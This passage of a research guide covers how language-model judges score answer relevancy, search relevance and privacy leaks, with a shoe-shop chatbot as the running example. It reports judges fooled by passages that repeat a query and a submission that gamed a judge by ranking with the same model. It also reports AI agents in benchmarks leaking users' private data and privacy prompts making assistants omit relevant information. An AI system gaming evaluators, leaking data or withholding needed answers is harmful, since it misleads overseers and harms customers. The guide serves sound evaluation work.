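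In the first case, the judge faulted the sentence for adding information "not explicitly stated". The interviewer indeed never says "I am astonished", but hardly anyone would understand "oh my god, that's a lot" differently. Han and colleagues conclude that the metric penalized sound inferences and rewarded sentences that stayed close to the topic of the excerpt. The third case may be worse, because nothing in the excerpt, at least in the shortened version, mentions extensive experience, so even a strictly literal judge should have rejected the sentence.

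The models' average scores show a similar mismatch. The judge gave Llama 4 Scout 4.82 out of 5 for faithfulness and Gemini 2.5 Pro 3.73, but people rated Gemini's interpretations as more accurate, at 3.61 against 3.25. Gemini often stopped mid-sentence, which may have lowered its score from the judge. Across the five models, the correlation between the judge's faithfulness scores and people's accuracy ratings was only 0.21. Five models are far too few to establish a correlation, and the human averages are based on only 12 sentences per model, so the study's individual examples are more informative than these figures.

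The raters had the full conversation around each excerpt, but the paper doesn't specify how much of it the judge received, so missing context could explain some of the disagreement between them. The raters also disagreed with one another about what the excerpts meant. The reliability of a single rater's scores was about 0.5, where 1 is perfect, and it reached 0.74 to 0.78 only when the researchers averaged three raters' scores.

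A shop would meet the same problem if it used a model to summarise complaints for its staff. Suppose a customer writes, "Third pair this month. Wonderful." and the summary reads, "The customer is annoyed about repeated problems." The customer never says this, so a literal judge would mark it as unsupported. The rubric could allow statements about tone or intention when the judge can point to the words that suggest them, and still require explicit support for facts such as the number of pairs. Two or three people should label a sample of these summaries first, because if they can't agree on what the customers meant, there is no clear standard for checking the judge's scores.

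## Scoring relevancy

A reply can be faithful to the shop's documents and still not answer the customer's question. Answer relevancy is meant to catch this failure. It measures how well an answer addresses the question, whether or not the answer is true. Context relevancy applies to the earlier search step and measures how closely the retrieved documents relate to the question. *LLM-FACETS* (Lucas, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) groups both with faithfulness as the "RAG triad".

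### Guessing the question from the answer

Es and colleagues, whose faithfulness formula appears above, also proposed a method for answer relevancy. The judge reads the answer and writes several questions that it would fit. An embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, then compares each of these questions with the real one. The score is the average similarity:

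answer relevancy = (1/n) × Σ sim(q, qᵢ)

Here q is the real question, the qᵢ are the generated ones and n is the number of generated questions. The similarity is the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers, which is 1 when they point the same way. If three generated questions have similarities of 0.92, 0.88 and 0.60, the score is 2.40 ÷ 3 = 0.80.

The idea is that a reader could work out the question from a good answer. The *Response Relevancy* page in the documentation for Ragas, the software that grew out of the paper, gives the example of a question asking where France is and what its capital is. From the answer "France is in western Europe", a judge can only produce questions about location, so the score drops.

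A perfect answer rarely scores 1, because the judge usually words the question differently from the customer. In the documentation, a correct one-sentence answer about the date of the first Super Bowl scores 0.917. Two different questions about shoes also tend to be somewhat similar, so the useful range of scores is narrower than the full scale.

The published formula also leaves out a rule in the code. *All for law and law for all* (2025), a study of legal question answering, found that the software also classifies answers as committal or noncommittal, with "I don't know" counted as noncommittal. According to AutoRAG-Research's *Response Relevancy* page, which describes a reimplementation, the score becomes 0 if every generation is flagged as noncommittal. When the legal study removed this penalty, the two prompts it compared both scored around 0.9. The study concluded that the average mainly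 reflected how often the system gave noncommittal answers. If a shop's average falls from 0.90 to 0.72, its answers may have drifted off topic, or a fifth of them may now be "I don't know".

Es and colleagues tested the method on pairs of answers in which one answer was deliberately incomplete. It picked the same answer as human annotators in 78% of pairs. Asking ChatGPT for a score out of 10 matched the annotators in 52% of pairs, and asking it to choose directly matched them in 40%, which is worse than guessing. The annotators initially agreed with each other on about 90% of pairs. *Evaluation of RAG Metrics for Question Answering in the Telecom Domain* (2024) accepted faithfulness and factual correctness as usable metrics after specialists analysed the output, but rejected both relevance metrics, partly because of doubts about cosine similarity.

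### Counting relevant statements

DeepEval's *Answer Relevancy* page describes a claim ratio with relevance to the question as the test:

answer relevancy = relevant statements ÷ all statements

Separate verdicts make this score easier to inspect than an average similarity, but tools weight borderline statements differently. Mastra counts each as 0.3 by default, while AX Foundry counts them in full. An answer with two relevant statements, one borderline and one irrelevant would score 0.575 in Mastra and 0.75 in AX Foundry.

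The table shows how both methods score four answers to the question "How long do I have to return these shoes?" The shop's policy allows 30 days. The last answer is for a hypothetical case where the search software failed to find the policy. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Answer | Similarities | Question method | Statement method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct: "You have 30 days from delivery." | 0.93, 0.91, 0.89 | 0.91 | 1/1 = 1.00 |
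| Padded: the same sentence, then "Our shop opened in 1987. The spring range is out now. Members get free socks." | 0.90, 0.58, 0.47 | 0.65 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| False: "You have 90 days from delivery." | 0.93, 0.91, 0.89 | 0.91 | 1/1 = 1.00 |
| Justified "I don't know": "I can't find a return period for these shoes." | 0.88, 0.86, 0.84 | 0, or 0.86 without the penalty | 1.00 or 0, depending on the judge |

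With DeepEval's default pass mark of 0.5, the padded answer passes by one method and fails by the other. The question method could miss the padding entirely if the judge wrote all three questions about the return period. The statement method, like the faithfulness ratio, ignores omissions, so "France is in western Europe" would score 1.00. A shop that worries about rambling should count statements, but one whose customers ask several things at once needs a check for completeness. Langfuse's *Answer relevance evaluation for LLM applications* provides such a check, a yes/no rubric that fails any answer covering only part of a question.

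Neither method distinguishes the true answer from the false one, nor is it meant to. But someone who sees "relevancy" on a dashboard could think it does, and a customer who relies on the 90 days will lose the refund.

Software company Snowflake tested its own answer-relevance judge on HotpotQA, a public set of questions, and reported 99% precision and 66% recall. If relevant answers are the positive class, the judge was almost always right when it accepted an answer but rejected about a third of the relevant ones. A low score is therefore a reason to read the answer before changing the chatbot.

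### Scoring "I don't know"

The two methods differ most in how they score honest refusals. Neither shows whether a refusal was justified, because that depends on whether the documents contain the answer, and the inputs don't include that information. Langfuse's rubric marks every refusal as not relevant, even an appropriate one, but records refusals in a separate field so the evaluator can examine them on their own.

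For a fixed set of test questions, people can record in advance whether the documents contain each answer. *MTRAG* (2025), a benchmark of longer conversations, does this for its own quality scores. If the documents don't contain the answer, "I don't know" scores 1 and any attempt to answer scores 0. If they do, "I don't know" scores 0 and other replies keep their normal score. A separate judge identifies the "I don't know" replies with over 97% accuracy. The shop could apply the same rule to relevancy.

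*CRAG* (2024), another benchmark, gives 1 point for a perfect answer, 0.5 for one with harmless errors, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong or irrelevant answer. Two chatbots that each answer 60 of 100 questions perfectly would both have a plain accuracy of 60%. On CRAG, one that makes up answers to the other 40 averages 0.2, while one that says "I don't know" to them averages 0.6.

*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tests whether systems refuse to answer "canaries", questions whose answers are verifiably absent from the knowledge base. The systems it compared answered between 16.7% and 98.1% of them. The shop could ask its chatbot about products it has never sold and count how often the chatbot replies confidently.

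Requests for clarification are harder to classify. CRAG puts them in the same category as empty responses, which score 0 points. *Unanswerability Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024) accepts them when the user's request is underspecified. The second rule makes more sense for a shop. If a customer with two recent orders asks "Can I send them back?", the chatbot should ask which pair.

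### Context relevancy, precision and recall

To score context relevancy, Es and colleagues have a judge copy out the sentences that could help answer the question:

context relevancy = extracted sentences ÷ all sentences in the context

If the shop's policy has 20 sentences and two of them fully answer the question, the score is only 0.10. The metric penalises irrelevant text because long contexts cost more to process and models often use them less well. But splitting the policy into shorter passages would raise the score without retrieving any new information. This was also the hardest of the three Ragas metrics to get right. It matched the annotators on 70% of pairs, and ChatGPT struggled to select the crucial sentences from long contexts.

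Two related metrics have the same names as the measures used earlier to test a judge, but here they describe the search. Databricks describes context precision as a measure of whether relevant documents rank above irrelevant ones. A common way to calculate it is to go down the list and, at each relevant document, find the share of documents so far that are relevant. The score is the average of those shares. If the relevant documents are in places 1 and 3, the score is (1/1 + 2/3) ÷ 2 = 0.83. If they are in places 2 and 3, it is (1/2 + 2/3) ÷ 2 = 0.58.

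Context recall measures how much of a reference answer the retrieved documents contain. If the reference mentions the deadline, the full refund and the free postage, but the documents cover only the first two, recall is 0.67. Someone has to write the reference, so this metric suits test sets better than live traffic.

*ragR* (2026), which describes a software package for such tests, recommends reading these scores together with faithfulness and answer relevancy to separate search failures from writing failures. A poor search can also lower answer relevancy, since the legal study found that noncommittal answers became less common as the system retrieved more context. DeepEval's page therefore isn't justified in attributing low answer relevancy to the model that writes the answers just because the metric doesn't use the retrieved documents.

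### Graded labels in search research

Search researchers have graded documents for relevance for decades, mostly with human assessors. At the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, teams submit ranked lists of passages for the same queries. Assessors grade the top passages from all the lists, and the grades determine each system's score. The examples below are invented, but they use TREC's 2024 scale.

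| Grade | Meaning | Example for the return-period question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | Devoted to the query and contains at least part of an answer | A returns page that gives the 30 days |
| 2 | Contains an answer, but unclear or buried in other material | General terms with the 30 days in paragraph 14 |
| 1 | Seems related but contains no part of an answer | Advice on packing shoes for return |
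| 0 | Has nothing to do with the query | A list of job openings |

This takes a lot of reading, with an average of 332 passages for each fully assessed query in 2024. Microsoft's search engine Bing has used language models alongside expert labellers since late 2022. *UMBRELA* (Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues, 2024) presents an open-source version of Bing's method. The prompt gives GPT-4o the query, a passage and the scale, with instructions to consider the intent behind the search, how well the passage matches it and how trustworthy the passage is before giving a grade.

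The largest test took place at TREC's 2024 track on retrieval-augmented generation. In *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (2024), Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues compared UMBRELA's grades with human assessors' grades on 27 queries and used each set to rank 77 submissions. They scored the submissions with nDCG@20, which rewards placing highly graded passages near the top of the first 20. Kendall's tau, a measure of how closely two rankings agree, was 0.89, which means the rankings put roughly one pair of submissions in 18 in opposite orders. Letting people filter or correct UMBRELA's grades brought no obvious benefit. The researchers concluded that UMBRELA could replace human assessors for comparing systems in tests of this kind.

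The match was much weaker for individual queries, with an average tau of 0.553. Individual grades also agree less well than system rankings. *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (Meng, Mo and colleagues, 2026) reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.42 to 0.50 between UMBRELA and the assessors on five earlier TREC collections, but a tau of 0.85 to 0.95 for system rankings on one common measure. Errors on single passages can largely cancel out over many queries, provided they don't favour particular systems. The shop could therefore use such grades to compare two search engines over a few hundred questions, but they are a poor basis for deciding whether one customer's search worked.

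Voorhees showed that human assessors also often disagree over single passages, but that evaluation results stay relatively stable across qualified assessors, as *Persona Conditioning as an Assessor-Sensitivity Probe for LLM-Based IR Evaluation* (2026) recounts. Upadhyay and colleagues couldn't afford a second set of human grades, so nobody knows what tau two human panels would have reached on the 2024 data.

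UMBRELA was generally more lenient than the assessors, partly because it drew inferences that they considered unwarranted. For a query about the Roman general Marius, it gave the top grade to a page of clues that described him without naming him, while the assessor gave the page 0. Sometimes the assessor was wrong. For a query about cancer on "the east coast", an assessor gave full marks to a passage about people of Eastern European heritage, and UMBRELA correctly rejected it.

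### Circularity

Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, objected that the high correlation is due in large part to weak systems, which any method can tell from strong ones. Among the 20 best systems, tau was only 0.51, so the judge and the people disagreed about 24% of pairs of systems. Researchers who claim to have beaten the best existing system need the judge to be reliable among these top systems. Clarke and Dietz acknowledge that, with 27 queries, some of this disagreement could be noise. Close competitors are also harder for any panel to separate.

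Their stronger argument is that grading passages for relevance and ranking them by relevance are the same task, so anyone can build the judge into a search engine. One team entered a run designed to exploit this. The team collected the top passages from 15 preliminary searches and ordered them using grades from GPT-4o, the model behind UMBRELA. The run ranked fifth when scored with UMBRELA and 28th when scored by people.

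Clarke and Dietz then simulated what would happen if every team reordered its results with UMBRELA's grades. The systems generally improved according to human judges, so UMBRELA is a good ranker, but its grades no longer measured the systems accurately. Tau fell to 0.63 among the top 60 systems and to −0.40 among the top five, where UMBRELA mostly reversed the human order. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 on UMBRELA's grades but between 0.68 and 0.72 on human grades.

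This simulation is an extreme case, because the ranker and the judge used identical grades. Meng and colleagues tested a more ordinary case with eight re-rankers, models that reorder search results. As judges, the re-rankers matched or beat UMBRELA in roughly 40 to 50% of comparisons with human assessments. But each tended to rate its own rankings highest, followed by those of models from the same family. Biases also appeared between families, so choosing a judge from another company reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. An organization that uses one model both to rank its documents and to grade them should have people label a sample before trusting any improvement.

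### Passages that repeat the query

In *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*, Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues (2025) compared nine models with TREC assessors on 4,222 passages and found a weakness that doesn't depend on the ranker. For the five strongest models, 82 to 98% of "not relevant" labels were correct, depending on the model and prompt, but only 39 to 69% of "relevant" labels were. Passages wrongly labelled relevant often contained the query's words without answering the query.

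To test this directly, the researchers inserted queries into passages of 100 random words. With a basic prompt, GPT-4 rated about 26% of these passages perfectly relevant. GPT-4o did well on these passages, but every model made more errors when the query was inserted into a real but irrelevant passage. Ratings from the basic prompt agreed well with people's in the usual validation, so that validation would not have exposed the fault. A shop's pages are full of text that contains a likely query but doesn't answer it. For example, a page that opens with "What if these shoes don't fit?" and then advertises insoles could easily get a high grade.

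These models are old now, but later work shows the same pattern. Mackenzie (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, found that several models inflated grades, both when they graded passages singly and when they compared two, and that the grades could depend heavily on passage length and surface wording. Snowflake's context-relevance judge shows the same imbalance. On TREC data, its recall was 87% but its precision was 51%, so roughly half the passages it labeled relevant were not.

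Mackenzie also found that judges often gave the inflated grades with high confidence. This is a problem for the compromise in *LLMs as Assessors* (2026), which is eventually meant to keep the model's confident labels and send only the doubtful ones to people. The shop should also have people check some of the confident "relevant" labels.

TREC's 2025 track replaced short queries with descriptions several sentences long and invited teams to submit automatic judges. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026) reports that the best of 36 submissions reached agreement fractions of only 0.30 to 0.34 with human assessors. Judges do better at ranking systems, though this depends on the measure. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) cites studies in which judges' labels ranked systems much as human labels did on nDCG, but not on precision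 or recall in the top ten results. As of late 2026, the evidence for using judges is good when the systems differ clearly and there are many queries. It is weak for picking a winner among the best systems, and weaker still for scoring a single document.

### Needs and mistakes in the question

Suppose the customer who asks about the return period has already worn the shoes outdoors, and the shop doesn't take back worn shoes. The most useful reply gives the 30-day period and adds that the shoes must be unworn. A judge that sees only the question and the reply may treat that condition as irrelevant, and according to DeepEval's page, caveats can lower the score of a correct answer. The rubric in *RAGXplain* (2025) gives its top rating only to answers that show a clear understanding of the user's situation, but the judge can only guess at that situation if its input doesn't describe it.

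*Formalized Information Needs Improve Large-Language-Model Relevance Judgments* (2026) reports that judges grade documents better when the information need is spelled out. The shop could do something similar by giving the judge the order record, or a short list of conditions that always count as relevant to questions about returns. But it can't do this for needs it doesn't know about.

A reply can also get a lower relevancy score for correcting the customer. Suppose someone asks how to claim the lifetime guarantee on a pair of shoes that has none. A good chatbot replies that there is no such guarantee and explains the 30-day return, while a bad one invents a claim form. A judge can easily reconstruct the customer's question from the invented answer, but the correction suggests a different question, such as whether the shoes have a guarantee at all. A judge that scores each statement might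 count the correction as relevant but not the sentence about returns, giving the accurate reply 0.5 and the invented one 1.00. The rubric should count correcting a false assumption as addressing the question, and the test set should include pairs like this one to check that the judge applies the rule.

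## Scoring privacy

If a customer asks the shoe shop's chatbot for a neighbour's delivery address and gets it, the answer is relevant and faithful to the order records, but it leaks personal information to someone who should not have it. Only four of the 43 metrics that Helmer and colleagues collected cover privacy, so an evaluator will probably have to write part of the privacy check. A metric called "privacy" may measure any of three things, and each needs its own method.

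| Question | Suitable method |
| --- | --- |
| Does the text contain personal data? | Pattern and name detectors, with a judge for unusual cases |
| How sensitive is the text? | A judge with a graded rubric |
| May this recipient have the information? | A judge whose rubric covers who is telling whom what, about whom and on what terms |

Checking a reply for personal data can give a different answer from checking it for a leak. When a chatbot reads a customer's own address back to her, the reply contains personal data but leaks nothing. When it tells her that her neighbour needed wide shoes after an operation, it reveals private information that a search for names and numbers would miss.

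### Finding personal data

Email addresses, phone numbers and card numbers have fixed formats, so ordinary software can search for them by pattern. Card numbers also end in a check digit, which rules out most random strings of digits. Names have no fixed format, so software usually finds them with a small model trained to recognise people, places and organisations. Both kinds of detector need little computing power and can run on the shop's own computers.

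Pattern detectors are much weaker on information without a standard form. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 AI agents on 936 office tasks, such as sending a manager an update on a job candidate, and counted how often protected information reached the wrong person. On average, the agents leaked 17.1% of the credit-card details and 29.4% of the US social security numbers, but 76.5% of the booking details and 84.7% of the personal preferences. The study kept only tasks on which another agent had already leaked something, so the rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. Even so, pattern detectors are best at finding the kinds of information that these agents leaked least.

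Checking a model's output against a list of known secrets doesn't solve the problem either. *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) examined a training set that penalises a model for writing any string on a forbidden list. About a tenth of the forbidden strings had four characters or fewer, such as "john" or "202", and could easily match harmless text. The penalty also misses any secret that the model paraphrases.

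Embeddings catch some paraphrases, but they can also give a low similarity score to a rewrite that hides very little. In *Comparing LLMs and Traditional Privacy Measures to Evaluate Query Obfuscation Approaches*, De Faveri, Faggioli and Ferro give the example of "Mr. Doe was born in 1985 and lives in LA", rewritten as "John D., in his 40s, lives in Los Angeles", which has a similarity of only 0.56. They also asked two language models to score how much scrambled search queries still revealed, and the scores correlated with embedding similarity at 0.74 to 0.89. The prompt accounts for some of that correlation, because it told the models to consider similarity of wording and meaning. De Faveri and colleagues have not yet compared the scores with human judgements.

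It makes sense for the shop to run the detectors on every reply and use a judge to catch descriptions such as "the lady opposite the church who sent back the wide boots". As in a faithfulness check, the judge should quote any passage it flags.

### Rating sensitivity

*LLM-as-a-Judge for Privacy Evaluation?* (Meisenbacher, Klymenko and Matthes, 2025) introduces a five-level rubric. *Distilling Human-Aligned Privacy Sensitivity Assessment from Large Language Models* (Loiseau, Sileo and colleagues, 2026) applies that rubric to a much larger collection of texts. The examples below come from that collection and have been shortened.

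| Level | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Harmless | A tweet celebrating the first day of spring |
| 2 | Mostly not private | A complaint that a parcel never arrived |
| 3 | Somewhat private | A work email about letters to three companies |
| 4 | Very private | A medical question about a friend, aged 61, who went to hospital |
| 5 | Extremely private | A post about severe anxiety since childhood |

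The scale combines how easily a reader could identify someone with how sensitive the subject is. The level 5 post gives no name. In the survey by Meisenbacher and colleagues, one participant called a text harmless whenever it didn't identify anyone, whatever it was about. Another judged mostly by topic and considered mental health more private than reviews. Both are reasonable readings of the word "private", but a single score doesn't show which one the judge used. An evaluator who cares about the difference should ask separately how identifiable the person is and how sensitive the subject is.

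Loiseau and colleagues also trained a small model to apply the scale and tested it on 555 court documents. Experts had marked the documents for direct identifiers, such as names and passport numbers, which point to one person, and indirect identifiers, such as age or profession, which narrow down the possibilities.

| Version of the documents | Average score | Rated harmless |
| --- | --- | --- |
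| Original | 3.25 | 25.2% |
| Direct identifiers masked | 2.91 | 30.5% |
| Indirect identifiers masked | 3.02 | 28.5% |
| Both masked | 1.39 | 84.1% |
| 30% of words masked at random | 3.56 | 17.3% |

The large drop when both kinds are masked is encouraging. Loiseau and colleagues also take the last row as a good sign, because it shows that the model doesn't give better scores just because text is masked. But deleting words at random can't disclose anything new, so the score should not have gone up. The model also rated a quarter of the original documents harmless, which is odd because they contained about 37 marked details each on average. The score seems to measure how sensitive a document looks. Loiseau and colleagues warn against using it to measure the risk that someone could identify the person.

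### Who receives the information

Suppose Sam's AI assistant sends the message "Sam's biopsy is on 12 March" either to his wife or to his employer. Only the message to his employer is likely to be a leak, and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity explains why. The theory defines privacy as information moving in ways that fit the norms of the setting, rather than as secrecy. Five things determine whether the information moves in such a way.

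| | Message to his wife | Message to his employer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sender | Sam's assistant | Sam's assistant |
| Recipient | His wife | His manager |
| Subject | Sam | Sam |
| Information type | Date of a medical procedure | Date of a medical procedure |
| Terms of transmission | Sam and his wife share medical news in confidence | Sam only wanted to ask for a day off |
| Likely verdict | Acceptable | Leak |

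A judge that receives only the sentence has the same input in both cases, so apart from random variation it must give both messages the same score, and one of those scores will be wrong. A stronger model would do no better, but adding the recipient to the prompt would let even a modest model tell the cases apart.

Knowing the recipient may not be enough to identify a leak. If Sam had asked the assistant to send his manager the date, the message to his employer would be fine. If he hadn't yet told his wife about the biopsy and wanted to tell her himself, the message to her would be the leak. The judge therefore also needs the terms, which usually means the user's request and any relevant policy.

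A shop could write its rubric as a list of who may see which information. The customer who placed an order may see everything in it. The courier may see the name, address and phone number, but not the reason for a return. No one else may see anything without the customer's agreement. The judge's prompt then has to state who is reading the reply and how the shop verified their identity.

Guo and colleagues used a more formal version called a contract. For each protected item, it records the subject, the type of information, the exact value and the people who must not receive it. To decide what to protect, they had a language model play three people, one strict about privacy, one pragmatic and one unconcerned, and kept an item only if all three objected to its disclosure. They also checked the contract against the text of a privacy law or policy. The judge, GPT-5.4, read the contract and the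 agent's outgoing messages, and had to identify the leaked value, where it went and at which step.

Guo and colleagues report high agreement between this judge and people. The contract makes judging easier because it already defines what counts as a leak, and the unanimity rule removed many borderline items. But all three personas were the same model under different instructions, so their agreement is not evidence that three people would agree.

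The agents also leaked different things on different attempts. Repeating each task five times raised the share of tasks with at least one leak by 4 to 19 percentage points. For Claude Opus 5 running in Claude Code, the share rose from 32.5% to 46.0%. A single run of a test question without a leak is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot will keep information private.

### Two studies with people

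Meisenbacher and colleagues tested the sensitivity rubric on 250 texts, 25 from each of ten collections that included tweets, work emails and mental-health blogs. *User Perceptions vs. Proxy LLM Judges* (Wu, Kaushik and colleagues, 2026) asked people about an assistant's replies in 90 scenarios from PrivacyLens, a test for AI assistants.

PrivacyLens starts from 493 short cases, based on regulations, research and crowdsourcing, and expands each into a detailed situation with a task, such as answering an email. It reported that models leaked sensitive information 26 to 39% of the time. An earlier test, ConfAIde, found that models could pick out private information in simple multiple-choice questions but still disclosed it when they summarised a meeting. Both tests are based on contextual integrity and used language models as judges. Wu and colleagues wanted to know whether ordinary users would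 agree with such judges.

| | Rating texts (2025) | Rating replies (2026) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Material | 250 texts written by users | 90 scenarios, each with a reply by GPT-5 |
| Task | Say how private the text is | Answer three questions about helpfulness and four about privacy |
| Setting described | No | Yes |
| People | 677, about 55 per text | 94, at least five per scenario |
| Judges | 13 | 5 |
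| Alpha among people | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Alpha among judges | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Judges compared with the average person | Close for the larger models | Correlations of 0.24 to 0.68 |

People showed little agreement with one another in both studies, but the researchers reached different conclusions. Meisenbacher and colleagues consider judges a good approximation of the average view of privacy, though not of any individual's. Wu and colleagues conclude that judges can't accurately estimate what users think.

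Differences between the tasks explain part of the gap. The 250 texts ranged from trivial tweets to confessions, so a judge that recognised only the topic would get much of the order right. In the other study, one model wrote all the replies, with instructions to protect privacy, and people considered 78% of them mostly or completely in line with privacy norms. The ratings therefore varied less, which tends to lower correlations. The judge also had to decide whether details suited a particular situation, which is harder than recognising a sensitive topic.

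The human averages were also noisier. If alpha roughly equals the reliability of one rater, an average over 55 people has a reliability of about 0.97, compared with about 0.74 for an average over five. Even a judge whose scores exactly matched the whole population's averages would reach a correlation of only about 0.86 with the five-person averages.

The range of 0.24 to 0.68 also mixes helpfulness with privacy. On the privacy questions alone, GPT-5 scored 0.68, Qwen-3 0.62, Gemma-3 0.60, Llama-3.3 0.27 and Mistral 0.07, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. No judge scored above 0.34 on helpfulness. The best judges therefore did noticeably better on privacy than the combined range suggests. In one scenario, all five participants pointed out credit-card details, but Mistral's output stated that there was no explicitly sensitive information such as financial data.

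Model size also mattered in the other study, where alpha was 0.83 between the two largest open models and 0.13 between the two smallest. Meisenbacher and colleagues found that models tended to rate texts as more private than people did, with an average of 2.6 against 2.4. For the mental-health blogs, no model's average was below the human average of 3.2. But the smallest models, with overall averages as high as 3.6, account for much of the overall difference. Six of the 13 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, gave lower overall averages than people, so a judge may not err on the side of caution.

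An average also hides real differences of opinion. When Wu and colleagues asked whether a reply respected privacy norms, participants chose opposite ends of the scale in 30% of the scenarios. Across repeated runs, four of the five model judges never gave opposite ratings to the same scenario, and GPT-5 did so in 1% of them. In one scenario, an assistant asked a childcare support network for advice and included the children's names. Three people objected, and two thought the names were relevant to the request. Better instructions for the raters probably wouldn't have settled this disagreement.

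The results support using a strong model to sort a large archive by how private most people would find each text, but not using its scores to decide whether a particular customer would accept a particular disclosure. As with toxicity, the shop has to decide on a policy first.

### Spotting a secret and deciding what is secret

Judges do much better when they are told which information is sensitive. PrivacyLens supplies a list of sensitive items, so its judge only has to check whether an item appears in the assistant's message. According to *PrivAct* (2026), this judge matched human labels on 92% of 153 message-item pairs, with a kappa of 0.82. The judge was an earlier version of the small Mistral model that did so badly in the study by Wu and colleagues.

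Agreement was similar in other tests. In 93 of 100 conversations in *PrivacyBench* (2025), a judge and a human reviewer agreed on whether a given secret had been revealed. In *MuPPET* (2026), which tests assistants in group conversations, kappa was 0.87 to 0.92 on 103 samples.

The remaining errors can be false alarms or missed disclosures. The *PrivacyBench* judge sometimes flagged hints, although its instructions were to count only full and explicit disclosure. In *CI-Work* (2026), a test of agents in company workflows, the judge agreed with the majority of three annotators in 88% of cases. Most of its errors were missed subtle disclosures, so the reported leak rates are probably too low.

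*Privacy Disclosure Control Benchmark (PDC-Bench)* (2026) reports 82 to 87% agreement between language model judges and human annotators on 400 outputs. The annotators saw neither the task nor the privacy constraint, so the figure measures agreement on what an output reveals, not on whether the assistant was allowed to reveal it.

A judge can also apply its list of sensitive information correctly and still give a wrong score, because the list itself is wrong. Tamber and colleagues describe a PrivacyLens scenario in which a woman asks her assistant to email a fertility clinic the details it needs for a consultation. The list marks her available dates, her questions for the doctor and her partner's relevant medical history as sensitive, so an assistant that does what she asked gets a bad score. When they had GPT-5.5 produce labels for another test, CIMemories, it made the opposite mistake and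 labeled it necessary for a job applicant to tell a potential employer about a past violation involving medication records.

To see how well judges do without a list, Tamber and colleagues collected 3,516 annotations from 599 people on pairs of replies by AI agents. In one scenario, an aid worker asked an agent to email a logistics officer the names, family sizes and registration numbers of households that needed extra rations. One reply sent only those details, while the other added notes on the children's malnutrition and a mother's swollen legs. The officer didn't need those notes, though a doctor might, and the annotator marked them as a leak.

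Human annotators agreed with one another on what counted as a leak at a kappa of 0.56. Four language-model judges, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, agreed with one another at 0.47 on average. On 60 replies that the researchers had carefully labelled themselves, the judges averaged 0.45 against those labels, and the annotators' majority vote scored 0.62. GPT-5.5 was the best judge at 0.59, nearly as good as the majority vote. With only 60 replies, small differences between these scores could be due to chance.

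Giving the judges the annotators' notes on the other reply to the same request raised their average kappa with the careful labels from 0.45 to 0.54. FaithJudge takes a similar approach to faithfulness. The shop could collect 20 or 30 difficult privacy cases, record what its staff decided and why, and include the cases most similar to each new reply in the judge's prompt.

A privacy evaluation should also measure what the chatbot leaves out. When the prompt stressed privacy, Claude Opus 4.7's leak rate across the test scenarios fell from 34.1% to 22.8%, but the share of replies that omitted something relevant rose from 10.8% to 16.5%. A chatbot that refused to tell customers anything about their own orders would have a leak rate of zero. Tamber and colleagues therefore report the share of replies that neither leak nor omit relevant information, which is a better target than the leak rate alone.

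### What the text doesn't reveal

Whether a reply violates someone's privacy depends partly on facts that are not in the text. A language model judge has no more access to those facts than a human reading the same text.

| Missing fact | Why the text is not enough | What could help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whether a name belongs to a real person | "Maria Keller, 14 Park Lane" could be a customer or an invented example | The customer database |
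| Whether the model memorised the data in training | The same address could come from an order record or from training text | Logs of retrieved documents, and tests against known training data |
| Whether the person consented | A named review reads the same with or without permission | The consent record |
| What a reader could infer by combining outputs | Each reply may be harmless on its own | The full history, and an attempt to identify the person |

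Memorisation is particularly hard to establish. If a chatbot produces a real address that appears in none of the logged documents, the address may come from the training data, but the model could also have generated it by chance, or the logging could have failed. Confirming memorisation requires access to the training data, which a shop that rents its model doesn't have.

Judges usually score one reply at a time, so they can miss details that identify someone only in combination. Suppose a shop's chatbot tells a caller that the winner of its prize draw lives in Whitby. The next day it mentions that the winner wears size 15 shoes, and later that he coaches a youth team. A judge could reasonably pass each reply, although the three together may identify him to many people in the town. Giving the judge the whole conversation history helps if one caller asked all three questions, but not if three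 callers shared their answers or the reader already knew the coach.

A low sensitivity score is not a mathematical guarantee of privacy. Differential privacy, for example, provides such a guarantee by adding controlled random noise, which limits how much the output reveals about the original data. The guarantee applies to the process that produced the text, so nobody can confirm it by reading a single output.

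### The judge also receives the private text

The shop has to send a customer's medical details to an outside company to ask that company's model whether a reply leaks them, so the check can itself become a disclosure. Loiseau and colleagues call this a paradox, and Meisenbacher and colleagues raise the same concern about data that isn't public. The judge's provider is another recipient by the standard of contextual integrity. The shop needs to know whether its contract and its customers' consent cover that use, how long the provider keeps the text, and who can read it. The judge's written explanations need the same care, because they often quote the passage the judge flagged.

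If the shop runs the judge on its own computers, it doesn't have to send the text to anyone else. In the study by Meisenbacher and colleagues, two larger open models, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 12B, came close to the commercial ones. However, a 70-billion-parameter model needs expensive hardware.

Loiseau and colleagues had Mistral Large 3, an open model with 675 billion parameters, rate about 200,000 public texts on the five-level scale, and then trained much smaller models to reproduce the ratings. The main one has about 150 million parameters. On the 250 texts that people had rated, its alpha with the average human rating was 0.737, compared with 0.716 for Mistral Large 3. A version with 17 million parameters reached 0.708.

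The small model's lead over its teacher is too slight to mean much on 250 texts. Loiseau and colleagues suggest that training on so many examples may have smoothed out some of the teacher's random errors, but they haven't tested this. The small model is still useful because it agrees with people about as well as its teacher does. It was least accurate in the middle of the scale, where it mostly confused neighbouring levels, so a strict cut-off between levels 2 and 3 would be a poor basis for blocking replies.

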